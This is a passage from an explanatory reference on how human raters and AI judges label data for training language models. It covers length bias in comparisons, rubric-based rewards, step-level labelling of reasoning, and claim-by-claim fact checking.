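To find out how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the excellent document unchanged and the weaker one rewritten by Claude. The new version was meant to be longer than the excellent document by as many words as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The attorneys chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

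Yang and colleagues interpreted the drop with a simple model. L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest, both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance was associated with length. The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the other differences between the documents stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful, because several hundred extra words may add useful analysis or padding. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length is 5.8% to 56.5%.

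Careful legal analysis often takes more words, so even an exact figure would not prove that the attorneys were biased towards length. In the original data, they were not clearly more likely to choose the longer document when the difference in length was large.

With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57.0% for comparisons, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. The difference is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the follow-up did not include rubric scoring. Still, the small gap casts some doubt on the large advantage comparisons had in the main results. The time they saved is open to the same doubt, because picking the longer document is quick, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

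### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics have another advantage, which JudgmentBench did not test. An expert can write a rubric once, and an AI judge can then apply it to every answer that a model produces during training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as a weighted share of the criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

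One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose that a model recommends the full 780 without a warning. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to each category of criterion, it would be marked roughly as follows:

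| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
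| Does not ignore the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

An answer that gives a dose five times too high gets a reward of 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38. An answer that only told the user to ask a doctor would get less.

The Moon landing answers have a similar problem. With equal weights for the two dates, the subtraction and the conclusion, B, C and D each score 0.5, although only B of the three reaches the right conclusion. If the conclusion has three times the weight of each other criterion, B scores 0.67, and C and D score 0.33.

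Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, list partial credit for confidently wrong answers as one way rubric rewards fail. They recommend criteria that test the smallest meaningful unit, not the smallest possible one. They also put the correct answer into each factual criterion so the AI judge doesn't have to remember it. Before using a criterion, its author marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees. The author then edits the answer so that the verdict should flip, and checks that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the author defined the term more exactly.

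Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with expert-written rubrics, mostly for business writing and scheduling. The share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and it improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of instruction following. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of expert data, so an independent replication would be valuable. A much smaller run in *Autorubric* (2026), also with expert-curated criteria, raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795. Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to select the best version of the model and to report its score.

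He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) used experts less directly in *AdvancedIF*. They trained one model on thousands of expert examples to write rubrics, and another on raters' verdicts and reasons to apply the rubrics. They then used both models to train Llama 4 Maverick, whose score on their instruction-following test rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

They also compared three ways of turning the marks into a reward. When an answer earned 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, the final score was the 58.1% above. When it earned the fraction of criteria it met, the score was only 53.6%. For an equal mix of the two rewards, He and colleagues report 55.7%, although the scores they give for its three categories average 52.8%. Mehta and colleagues argue for fractional rewards because a model can learn from the difference between meeting 15 of 30 criteria and meeting 28. The test behind the Meta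 result counts only answers that meet every criterion, so that result doesn't refute their argument. For factual answers, it makes sense to combine the two rewards differently, giving nothing if an answer fails an essential criterion and otherwise the fraction of the remaining criteria it meets.

In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues used mostly model-written rubrics, but one experiment included rubrics by physicians. These came from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 physician-written criteria. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

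| What the AI judge used to score answers in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics were much better than no guidance, but only 3.1 points better than a reference answer, and no better than rubrics that a model derived from a reference answer. The test somewhat favours rubrics because it also marks answers with physician-written rubrics. In all five runs, the AI judge gave a single overall rating, so the experiment shows that rubrics improve an AI judge's ratings but does not show that adding up criteria works best. The table also includes no models that learned from human comparisons. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether rubrics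 derived from reference answers would match expert-written ones in fields such as law, where experts dispute the reference answers.

The cost of physicians' time is the main reason to look for substitutes. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose criteria for each medical question and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts rated the resulting rubrics as more clinically relevant than rubrics from a single model. Criteria that all three models support can still be wrong, because models can make the same mistake.

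Even with a good rubric, physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets it. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.512). Their scores for whole cases differed by an average of 0.235, where full marks is 1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions about Chinese medical cases and found substantial but uneven agreement.

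AI judges agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other. On 52 of the English HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* reports agreement scores of 0.667 to 0.674 between AI judges and physicians, compared with 0.728 among physicians. The scores are a form of F1, where 1 is perfect. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a similar measure, using a larger sample of HealthBench answers. AI judges can therefore do much of the marking, but they can't clarify a disputed criterion.

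### Matching the form to the task

When a question has one right answer, marking answers right or wrong, or checking them with a program, provides most of the information, and comparisons are useful mainly for choosing among correct answers. A short rubric can cover what the check misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps which a right-or-wrong reward would accept. In the Moon landing example, a criterion for the dates would distinguish A from B.

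Rubrics suit longer tasks for which an expert can list the requirements in advance, such as medical advice or a request with many constraints. They take a lot of work to write, but developers can reuse them for every answer the model produces and see which requirements an answer failed. Any error that makes the whole answer unacceptable, such as a dangerous dose, should override the points earned elsewhere.

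Comparisons are better for work whose quality experts can recognise more easily than define, such as a persuasive brief or an essay. Given the JudgmentBench follow-up, anyone collecting comparisons should control for length, at least by including many pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Raters should also mark serious errors separately, so that a well-written false answer doesn't win unnoticed. Ranking is an efficient alternative if the answers are short enough to keep in mind together.

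Ratings are most useful when developers need to know whether answers are good enough, not just which is best. They are also practical for feedback from users, who usually see one answer and may respond with only a click.

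## Labelling a chain of reasoning step by step

Labelling each step shows where the reasoning went wrong, which a verdict on the whole answer doesn't. When a 15-step solution ends in the wrong number, most of the steps may be fine, but a reward model trained only on the result has to learn to identify the faulty step without being shown it. Step labels can also expose faulty reasoning behind a right answer. To produce them, somebody has to read and understand every step.

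### The two founding protocols

Later projects took much of their method from two early ones. The models from those early projects are long obsolete, but the rules their raters followed are still worth knowing, because small differences in the rules change what the labels mean.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Each rater saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A mistake was major if the step contained an incorrect statement, or if the solution could no longer reach the correct answer without undoing that step. A true step could therefore count as a major mistake if it led the wrong way. The researchers then labelled every step before the mark as correct,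 and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect.

The researchers wanted difficult cases, so they took three solutions to each problem for which the model's most common answer was wrong. They then removed about 20% of the data because some raters disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger dataset from OpenAI, PRM800K, with about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions. GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Raters labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. They saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

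Lightman and colleagues describe "neutral" in two inconsistent ways. In their main description, a neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. In their summary of the raters' instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress, and any other step is negative. A step that just repeats the question is neutral under the instructions but would probably be positive under the main description. A misleading but valid step is neutral under the main description but probably negative under the instructions. Anyone who reuses the labels should look at examples of neutral steps before deciding how to treat them.

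In the first phase, raters judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the data, raters received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This took about as much work as judging each solution as a whole, because a rater without an answer key has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

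To choose which solutions to label, the researchers ranked the model's solutions with their best process reward model so far and sent raters the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these, so the labels would be useful for training it. They did this for ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

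The finished reward model failed to detect a convincing mistake in a solution to a probability problem. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up as they began. The solution counts 30 possible exchanges and says that five of them return the same colour, because there are five colours. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received, so ten exchanges work, and the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6. A rater who reads quickly could easily accept the faulty step too.

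### From step labels to a score

Suppose that the prompt is "Pens cost $3 each, and the shop takes 10% off orders over $50. What do 20 pens cost?" The right answer is $54. A model writes five steps, and a careful rater labels them:

| Step | Labels under Uesato and colleagues | Labels under Lightman and colleagues | Each step judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Twenty pens at $3 cost $60. | Correct | Positive | Valid |
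| 2. $60 is over $50, so the discount applies. | Correct | Positive | Valid |
| 3. 10% of $60 is $10. | Incorrect | Negative | Invalid |
| 4. $60 minus $10 is $50. | Incorrect | None | Valid |
| 5. The pens cost $50. | Incorrect | None | Valid |

Step 4 has a different record in every column. In the DeepMind data, the label records whether the steps so far are correct, so "incorrect" is right even though the subtraction is valid. An auditor who thought the label applied only to the subtraction would conclude that the rater had made a mistake.

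A process reward model makes a prediction for every step, so to compare whole solutions, developers need to combine its predictions into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct, and counted neutral steps as correct. If the reward model is suspicious of step 3, the faulty solution might score

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.15

and a correct solution of the same length might score

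0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.84

The developers would then choose the second solution. The two values of 0.90 after the mistake mean little, because raters stopped at the first negative step and the model was not trained on any labels for later steps. This does no harm here, since one low factor is enough to make the whole score low.

Multiplying the step probabilities slightly favours short solutions. Five steps with a probability of 0.97 each give 0.86, while 20 such steps give 0.54. Using the lowest probability instead of the product would avoid this, and Lightman and colleagues found it worked almost as well, solving 77.6% of test problems compared with 78.2% for the product.

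### What the founding experiments found

Uesato and colleagues measured trace error, the share of solutions with the right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. For each method, two raters checked 200 solutions with the right final answer. The table gives the average of their verdicts and a range. The lower end of the range counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the upper end counts those in which at least one did.

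| Training, and how the final solution was chosen | Trace error | Range | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown five examples, then trained on final answers; majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% | 23.5% |
| Imitated human solutions, then trained on final answers; majority vote | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% | 20.2% |
| Imitated human solutions, then trained with a process reward model, which also chose | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% | 12.9% |
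| Imitated human solutions, then trained with an outcome reward model, which also chose | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |

A majority vote takes the most common final answer from 96 solutions written by the model. Training on final answers teaches the model to imitate its own solutions that end in the right answer, even if their reasoning is nonsense. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model gets the right answer, 12, but writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

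The range in the first row matters as much as the average. In about 24% of those solutions, one rater saw an error and the other did not, which is three times the share in which both saw one. Some of the marked errors were surely rating mistakes. One rater marked a solution as wrong because of a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered it correct. With so much noise, the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is meaningless, but noise is less likely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

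Step labels alone don't explain that gap, because the method with the lowest trace error used an outcome reward model instead. The second method in the table also reduced its trace error from 12.1% to 3.7% when an outcome reward model, rather than a majority vote, chose among its solutions. Uesato and colleagues suggest this is because the outcome reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the answer itself. They also warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The best methods still drew on human reasoning, because they began by imitating solutions that people had written.

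Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result in favour of step labels, with harder problems and much more data. Their process reward model chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. They also tried 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each:

| Exam | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote | Questions |
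|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 60 |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 45 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% | 84 |
| All | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 234 |

The two reward models had different training sets, so the 9.1-point difference can't be attributed to step labels alone. The process reward model learned from PRM800K, which includes carefully chosen wrong solutions. The outcome reward model learned from 100 random solutions to each problem, a set about ten times as large that did not overlap with PRM800K.

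For a fairer test, the researchers needed both step labels and outcome labels on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model to label the solutions and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every amount of data. The researchers also estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each labelled solution about 2.6 times as useful. These results depend on how well the large model matches human labelling, but they do show that the difference in training sets can't fully explain the earlier advantage of step labels.

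The two projects disagree less than they appear to. According to Lightman and colleagues, a small amount of step labelling and a large amount of outcome labelling lead to similar results, and Uesato and colleagues had made roughly this comparison. Step labelling does better when there are more step labels. However, Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models choose among finished solutions. They didn't use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, which is a harder test for any approximate score.

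### Outside mathematics

Answers to general questions depend on outside facts as well as logic. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had raters judge logic and sourcing in separate tasks to build REVEAL, a test set for automatic checkers.

In the logic task, raters read the whole chain and assumed that every outside fact was true. They marked whether each step was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both, and then judged the inferences. One answer states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is false, but the comparison is valid and passes. In the sourcing task, raters compared a single step with a paragraph from Wikipedia and decided whether the paragraph fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it,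 or neither supported nor contradicted it. In the Moon landing example, raters in the logic task would reject the wrong subtraction in D and accept the one in C, and raters in the sourcing task would catch C's false date.

Jacovi and colleagues separated the tasks because they require different kinds of attention that can interfere with each other. The split also let the researchers give some raters only the task that suited them. In the main test set, 18.5% of answers contained a logical error, and 77.3% contained at least one step without full support. The second figure overstates the number of false claims. When the researchers checked 40 unsupported steps by hand, they found that only 19 were false. Most of the others were true but needed knowledge that the retrieved paragraph lacked.

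Five raters judged each item. If fewer than three agreed on the label for any step, the researchers moved the whole answer to a separate collection of hard cases. They moved 18% of answers. Among the disputed logical steps in that collection, 42% involved a calculation or unit, and 31% involved an unclear reference. In 29%, an earlier step was invalid, which made it hard to say whether the later one followed. In the logic task, the researchers therefore left steps after a logical error undefined, much as PRM800K left them unlabelled.

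Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, built a newer test set with 3,595 solutions in science and logic, which average 13.7 steps. Three raters marked the first wrong step in each solution, gave its type and explained the cause. The types are close to the distinctions in this reference:

- Knowledge-based error: the step brings in outside knowledge that is false.
- Factual error: the step contradicts information in the problem. If the problem says that John lives in New York and the step puts him in London, the error belongs here.
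- Computational error: the arithmetic is wrong.
- Logical error: the conclusion doesn't follow from the available information.

"Factual" here refers to what Lee and Hockenmaier call a lack of groundedness, not to a judgement about the world.

If the three raters disagreed, each saw the others' verdicts and explanations and could change sides or argue back. A second round followed if they still disagreed. Sun and colleagues then discarded solutions that still had no majority verdict, as well as those with a wrong final answer in which the raters had found no error, about 15% in total. The share of remaining solutions on which all three raters agreed ranged from 72.0% for mixed forms of logic to 92.1% for inductive reasoning. These figures are high, but the raters had discussed their verdicts, so the figures don't measure how often three people working alone would agree.

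Removing disputed items makes sense for a test set, whose verdicts have to be right. In training data, however, the discarded solutions are likely to contain the subtle errors that are most important for a reward model to learn about. Jacovi and colleagues kept disputed items with the full spread of votes, which at least allows others to use them later.

In law, step labels can reveal that a correct conclusion rests on a bad argument. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) had people examine 120 chains of reasoning about US civil procedure, with about 537 steps in total. Their list of errors separates faults in the premises, such as misreading a rule, from faults in the conclusion. One category is for a right conclusion from false premises, which would include Answer B in the Moon landing example, with its two false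 dates and right total. Another is for a right conclusion from incomplete premises, which is harder to apply because the rater must decide how much an argument can leave unsaid.

### Correcting the faulty step

Raters can also correct the mistakes they find. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) used this method for tasks in which a model must call several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. The model first writes a plan, then works in steps that each contain a thought, a choice of tool and an input for the tool. Raters mark each of these parts as correct or incorrect and rewrite the incorrect ones. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until it reaches the final answer. The dataset has 485 prompts and 1,731 step labels.

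In the pens example, the rater would change $10 to $6 in step 3, and the model would then subtract $6 from $60. Every new step starts from correct work, so the problem of what to do with steps after a mistake doesn't arise. Like a rewritten answer, each repair also gives developers a pair to compare, the original step and its correction. Nath and colleagues used such pairs to test whether models could pick the human correction.

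The method depends on raters who can do the task themselves. Nath and colleagues checked every example by hand, had three trusted raters help with a final review, and then re-examined every task on which four strong models all disagreed with the recorded answer. The criterion is also somewhat ambiguous. A step is correct if it is a reasonable action towards the final answer, which combines validity with usefulness, so a valid calculation that the task doesn't need might fail.

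Nath and colleagues also compared reward models. Those trained on steps chose the best solution more often than those trained on outcomes, with improvements of 19% for solutions from a base model and 11% for solutions from a fine-tuned one. A language model, not a person, had labelled and corrected the training steps, so the result supports labelling individual steps whether or not a person does it.

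### Judging complete solutions and proofs

A person grading a mathematical proof has to decide whether the whole argument holds, because there is no final number for a program to check against an answer key. This is hard even for school problems. When Uesato and colleagues had two raters find the first mistake in solutions from their training data, the raters agreed 92% of the time. When the raters judged whether a solution with the right answer was sound throughout, they agreed 87% of the time, but most of that agreement could be due to chance, because nearly all of the solutions were sound. The researchers think that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while faulty steps that still lead to a right answer tend to be subtle.

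A grader of proofs always faces the harder of these tasks, because they can't use the final answer to catch an oversight, as Sun and colleagues did when they found wrong solutions that their raters had accepted. Harder problems also give more opportunities for hidden errors. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test set in which experts marked the first error in mathematical solutions. For olympiad-level problems, up to 51.8% of the solutions with right answers contained invalid reasoning.

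Grades for proofs are most useful if graders work separately at first and name the step that fails. If one grader accepts a proof and another rejects it at line 12, a third person can settle the disagreement by reading line 12 and whatever it depends on. Scores alone, such as 7 and 3 out of 7, don't show the third person where the graders disagree. Graders should also report how often they agreed before any discussion, because later agreement partly reflects who argued better.

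### Automatic step labels

Reading every step takes raters a lot of work, so developers have looked for substitutes. One method needs only a known final answer. Developers cut off a solution after a given step, have a model complete it many times, and use the share of completions that reach the correct answer as the label for that step. In the pens example, suppose 9 of 10 completions after step 2 end in $54, but only 2 of 10 after step 3 do. Step 2 is then labelled 0.9 and step 3 is labelled 0.2, without a rater reading either.

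These labels measure whether a step is useful for reaching the answer, not whether it is valid. A wrong step gets a high label if the model tends to correct the mistake later, while a valid one gets a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for process reward models built on the same base model, and those trained on usefulness were significantly worse at finding invalid steps. They also report that selecting training examples by both usefulness and validity produced a strong reward model, so the automatic labels have some value when combined with other labels.

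Another substitute is a language model that reads the steps as a rater would. For their legal reasoning data, Mishra and colleagues built a checker from several calls to GPT-4o. It found about 87% of the premise errors that people had marked, and correctly accepted between 86% and 94% of sound premises, depending on which model had written them. When errors are rare, many of the checker's warnings are false. If 10 out of 100 premises are wrong, for example, it finds about 9 of them but also flags between 6 and 12 sound ones.

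LSR-Ben is a newer test. It scores a checker by the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the exact first error in faulty solutions and one for passing sound solutions, so a checker that calls every solution sound scores zero.

| Checker | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |
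| VersaPRM, trained on more than mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning at length first | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning at length first | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Every checker does much worse outside mathematics, and process reward models decline the most. In solutions with an error, the four best process reward models missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average and raised a false alarm before it 22.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% and 28.6% for the four best general language models. Training would reward bad reasoning when a checker misses an error and punish good reasoning when it raises a false alarm, so developers might want to use both kinds of checker and send disagreements to a person.

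The scores show that automatic labels can replace human raters more safely in mathematics than in science or logic. But they don't measure how far the machines are from human raters, because the correct labels came from three people who had compared notes, and a person working alone would not match those labels every time.

Researchers disagree about whether developers need process reward models. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the debate over models that reason at length, and cite a 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its R1 model. There are good practical reasons to do without a process reward model. The labels are expensive if people make them and unreliable if models do, especially outside mathematics. The reward model may also need regular retraining as the solutions change. When Lightman and colleagues tried this in their smaller experiments, the retraining became unstable for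 reasons they couldn't find. A learned score can also be fooled, as the problem with the coloured balls shows.

A program that checks the final answer avoids these problems but ignores the reasoning. That may be acceptable to developers who only want correct answers to checkable questions. It is less attractive for teaching or legal advice, where the user relies on the argument as well as the result.

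### Where step labels fail

The founding protocols assume that a mistake invalidates every later step. Newer models, however, often correct their own mistakes partway through a solution. In the pens example, the model might write "10% of $60 is $10", then "Wait, 10% of $60 is $6", and finish with $54. Under the OpenAI protocol, labelling stops at the first of these statements, so the correction gets no label. Under the DeepMind protocol, the correction is labelled "incorrect" because it comes after a major mistake. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalise a model for correcting itself.

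Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing methods of step evaluation were not designed for reasoning that backtracks. Raters would need another label for a mistake that the solution later withdraws. The withdrawn step could keep its negative label without affecting the verdict on the solution, as long as the final argument doesn't depend on it. Raters should also distinguish claims from trial guesses. In one solution from Lightman and colleagues, the model looks for a square root of 2 modulo 23. It tries 3, correctly notes that this doesn't work, and moves on to 5. The first guess fails, but every statement about it is true, so no step deserves a negative label.

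Step boundaries also cause trouble. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, but most models don't do this. Some of the solutions that Sun and colleagues collected had very short steps with missing logic, and others had long paragraphs containing several inferences. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to insert new breaks without changing the text. It altered the content in fewer than 1% of cases, and they excluded any solution whose final answer had changed. They checked 360 solutions by hand and found that the steps had become more even.

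How a solution is divided into steps matters because each label applies to a whole step. If steps 1 to 3 of the pens solution were a single step, the rater would have to mark all of it negative, including two correct statements. Shorter steps get more exact labels, but they take more work to label and lower the product of the probabilities even if the text stays the same. Scores are comparable only if the same rule was used to divide the solutions.

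Raters also have to decide how much a solution may skip. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset treats as a necessary step and another as unnecessary. A rater who expects every inference to be written out will find gaps where another sees normal brevity. Instructions can reduce this difference by specifying the intended reader, for instance a student who has taken the course but has not seen the problem.

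The length of a chain may be the hardest limit to overcome. In the LSR-Ben project, a rater needed about 10 minutes for one solution and was paid $2. Three ratings for each of the 3,595 solutions come to about 1,800 hours and $21,570, without counting the discussions or the discarded solutions. At the same pace per step, a chain of 200 steps would take nearly two and a half hours.

Longer chains are also harder to label without error. Suppose that a rater judges each step correctly 99% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The chance of getting every label right is then 87% for 14 steps and 13% for 200. The real chance for a long chain could be lower, because the rater gets tired and has to remember definitions or assumptions from many steps earlier.

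Developers can shorten the task by having raters judge only the final written solution and skip the exploration before it. This also avoids most of the difficulty with backtracking, and it is enough if users will see only that solution. But a bad argument in the exploration can still determine which solution the model writes up. Raters can also save time by labelling random passages. This can give a fair estimate of how common bad steps are, as long as raters see enough of the earlier text to judge each passage, but it won't establish that any particular solution is sound.

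## Giving raters evidence and AI help to check facts

A rater can check a deduction by rereading the steps before it. Dates and names are harder to check because the rater has to know them or look them up, and a long answer may contain dozens. Developers can reduce this work by splitting the answer into small claims, finding sources for each claim, or showing raters what an AI system concluded. The AI system's conclusion is the most persuasive of these, and a wrong one can make raters less accurate than they would be without help.

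### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one thing.
2. Search for sources that support or contradict each claim.
3. Judge each claim against those sources.
4. Combine the verdicts into one verdict on the sentence or the whole answer.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to biographies that three AI systems wrote of 183 people. A language model drafted the list of claims in each biography, and raters corrected it. Other raters then marked each claim as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. An answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a system's score is the average over the questions it answers. The version of ChatGPT available at the time made about 35 claims per biography and scored 58.3%.

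Judging whole sentences would have hidden much of this, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. But splitting sentences into claims can also lose information. For example, someone could carelessly split "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911". Both claims are true, even though the original sentence is false because her 1911 prize was for chemistry. Whoever splits a sentence has to keep details together when its truth depends on their combination.

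The same verdicts can give different results depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose a biography has 30 claims in seven sentences, and three of the sentences contain one false claim each. Then 90% of the claims are supported, but only four of the seven sentences, or 57%, are free of false claims. If the whole biography has to be free of errors to pass, it fails.

The share of claims that are supported is useful for comparing systems but risky as a reward. Min and colleagues gave every claim the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death, and a model could raise its score by adding trivial true statements. The score also doesn't account for omissions or for questions the system declines to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the equal weights.

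Checking every claim is slow, and Min and colleagues paid raters $15 to $25 an hour, which came to about $4 per biography. Checking only the opening claims would save money but overstate the model's accuracy, since errors became more common later in the text. The researchers also built an automatic checker whose estimates of a system's overall score were off by less than 2%. That is good enough for ranking systems, but it is weaker evidence that the individual verdicts are right, because opposite mistakes cancel out in an average. In training, each mistake would wrongly reward or punish a particular answer.

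### Supported by a source, or true

Raters in the *FActScore* project judged whether Wikipedia supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. Min and colleagues chose this standard because sources can conflict and raters need something definite to check against. Support in this sense resembles groundedness, so a supported claim can still be false.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) found many claims that were supported but false. Their model, GopherCite, searched the web and gave a short answer with a word-for-word quotation from one page. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and then chose the better of two answers. The instructions for "supported" did require enough evidence "to convince you that the whole answer is true", and they excluded answers that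 the rater knew to be false.

The researchers then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat falsehoods. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer as both plausible and supported, as they did 59.3% of the answers overall. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect replies for comparison, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

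Raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were not literally true, so clearer instructions would have helped. Requiring a quotation creates a harder problem. Probably no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model can quote the slogan to support the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. Menick and colleagues give another example, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. It is easy to believe, but supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. A quotation can also be accurate but misleading, for instance if it comes from a study that several later studies failed to replicate.

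Raters also mark claims as unsupported for different reasons. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims by the search-based system PerplexityAI that raters had marked as not supported. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true, though one of these was that an actor had donated money to charities, which a page could easily omit. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, and one came from a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. The other three were rating mistakes. In one of them, the rater read the page of Zamfir Arbore, a Romanian journalist, but the claim about his work was on the page of the newspaper that employed him.

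A verdict on a claim should include the passage it is based on and the date of the search. An auditor can then tell a contradicted claim from one that nobody could find evidence about, and can reject a source without repeating the whole check. Developers who train on the label "supported" alone partly reward a model for finding something to quote.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

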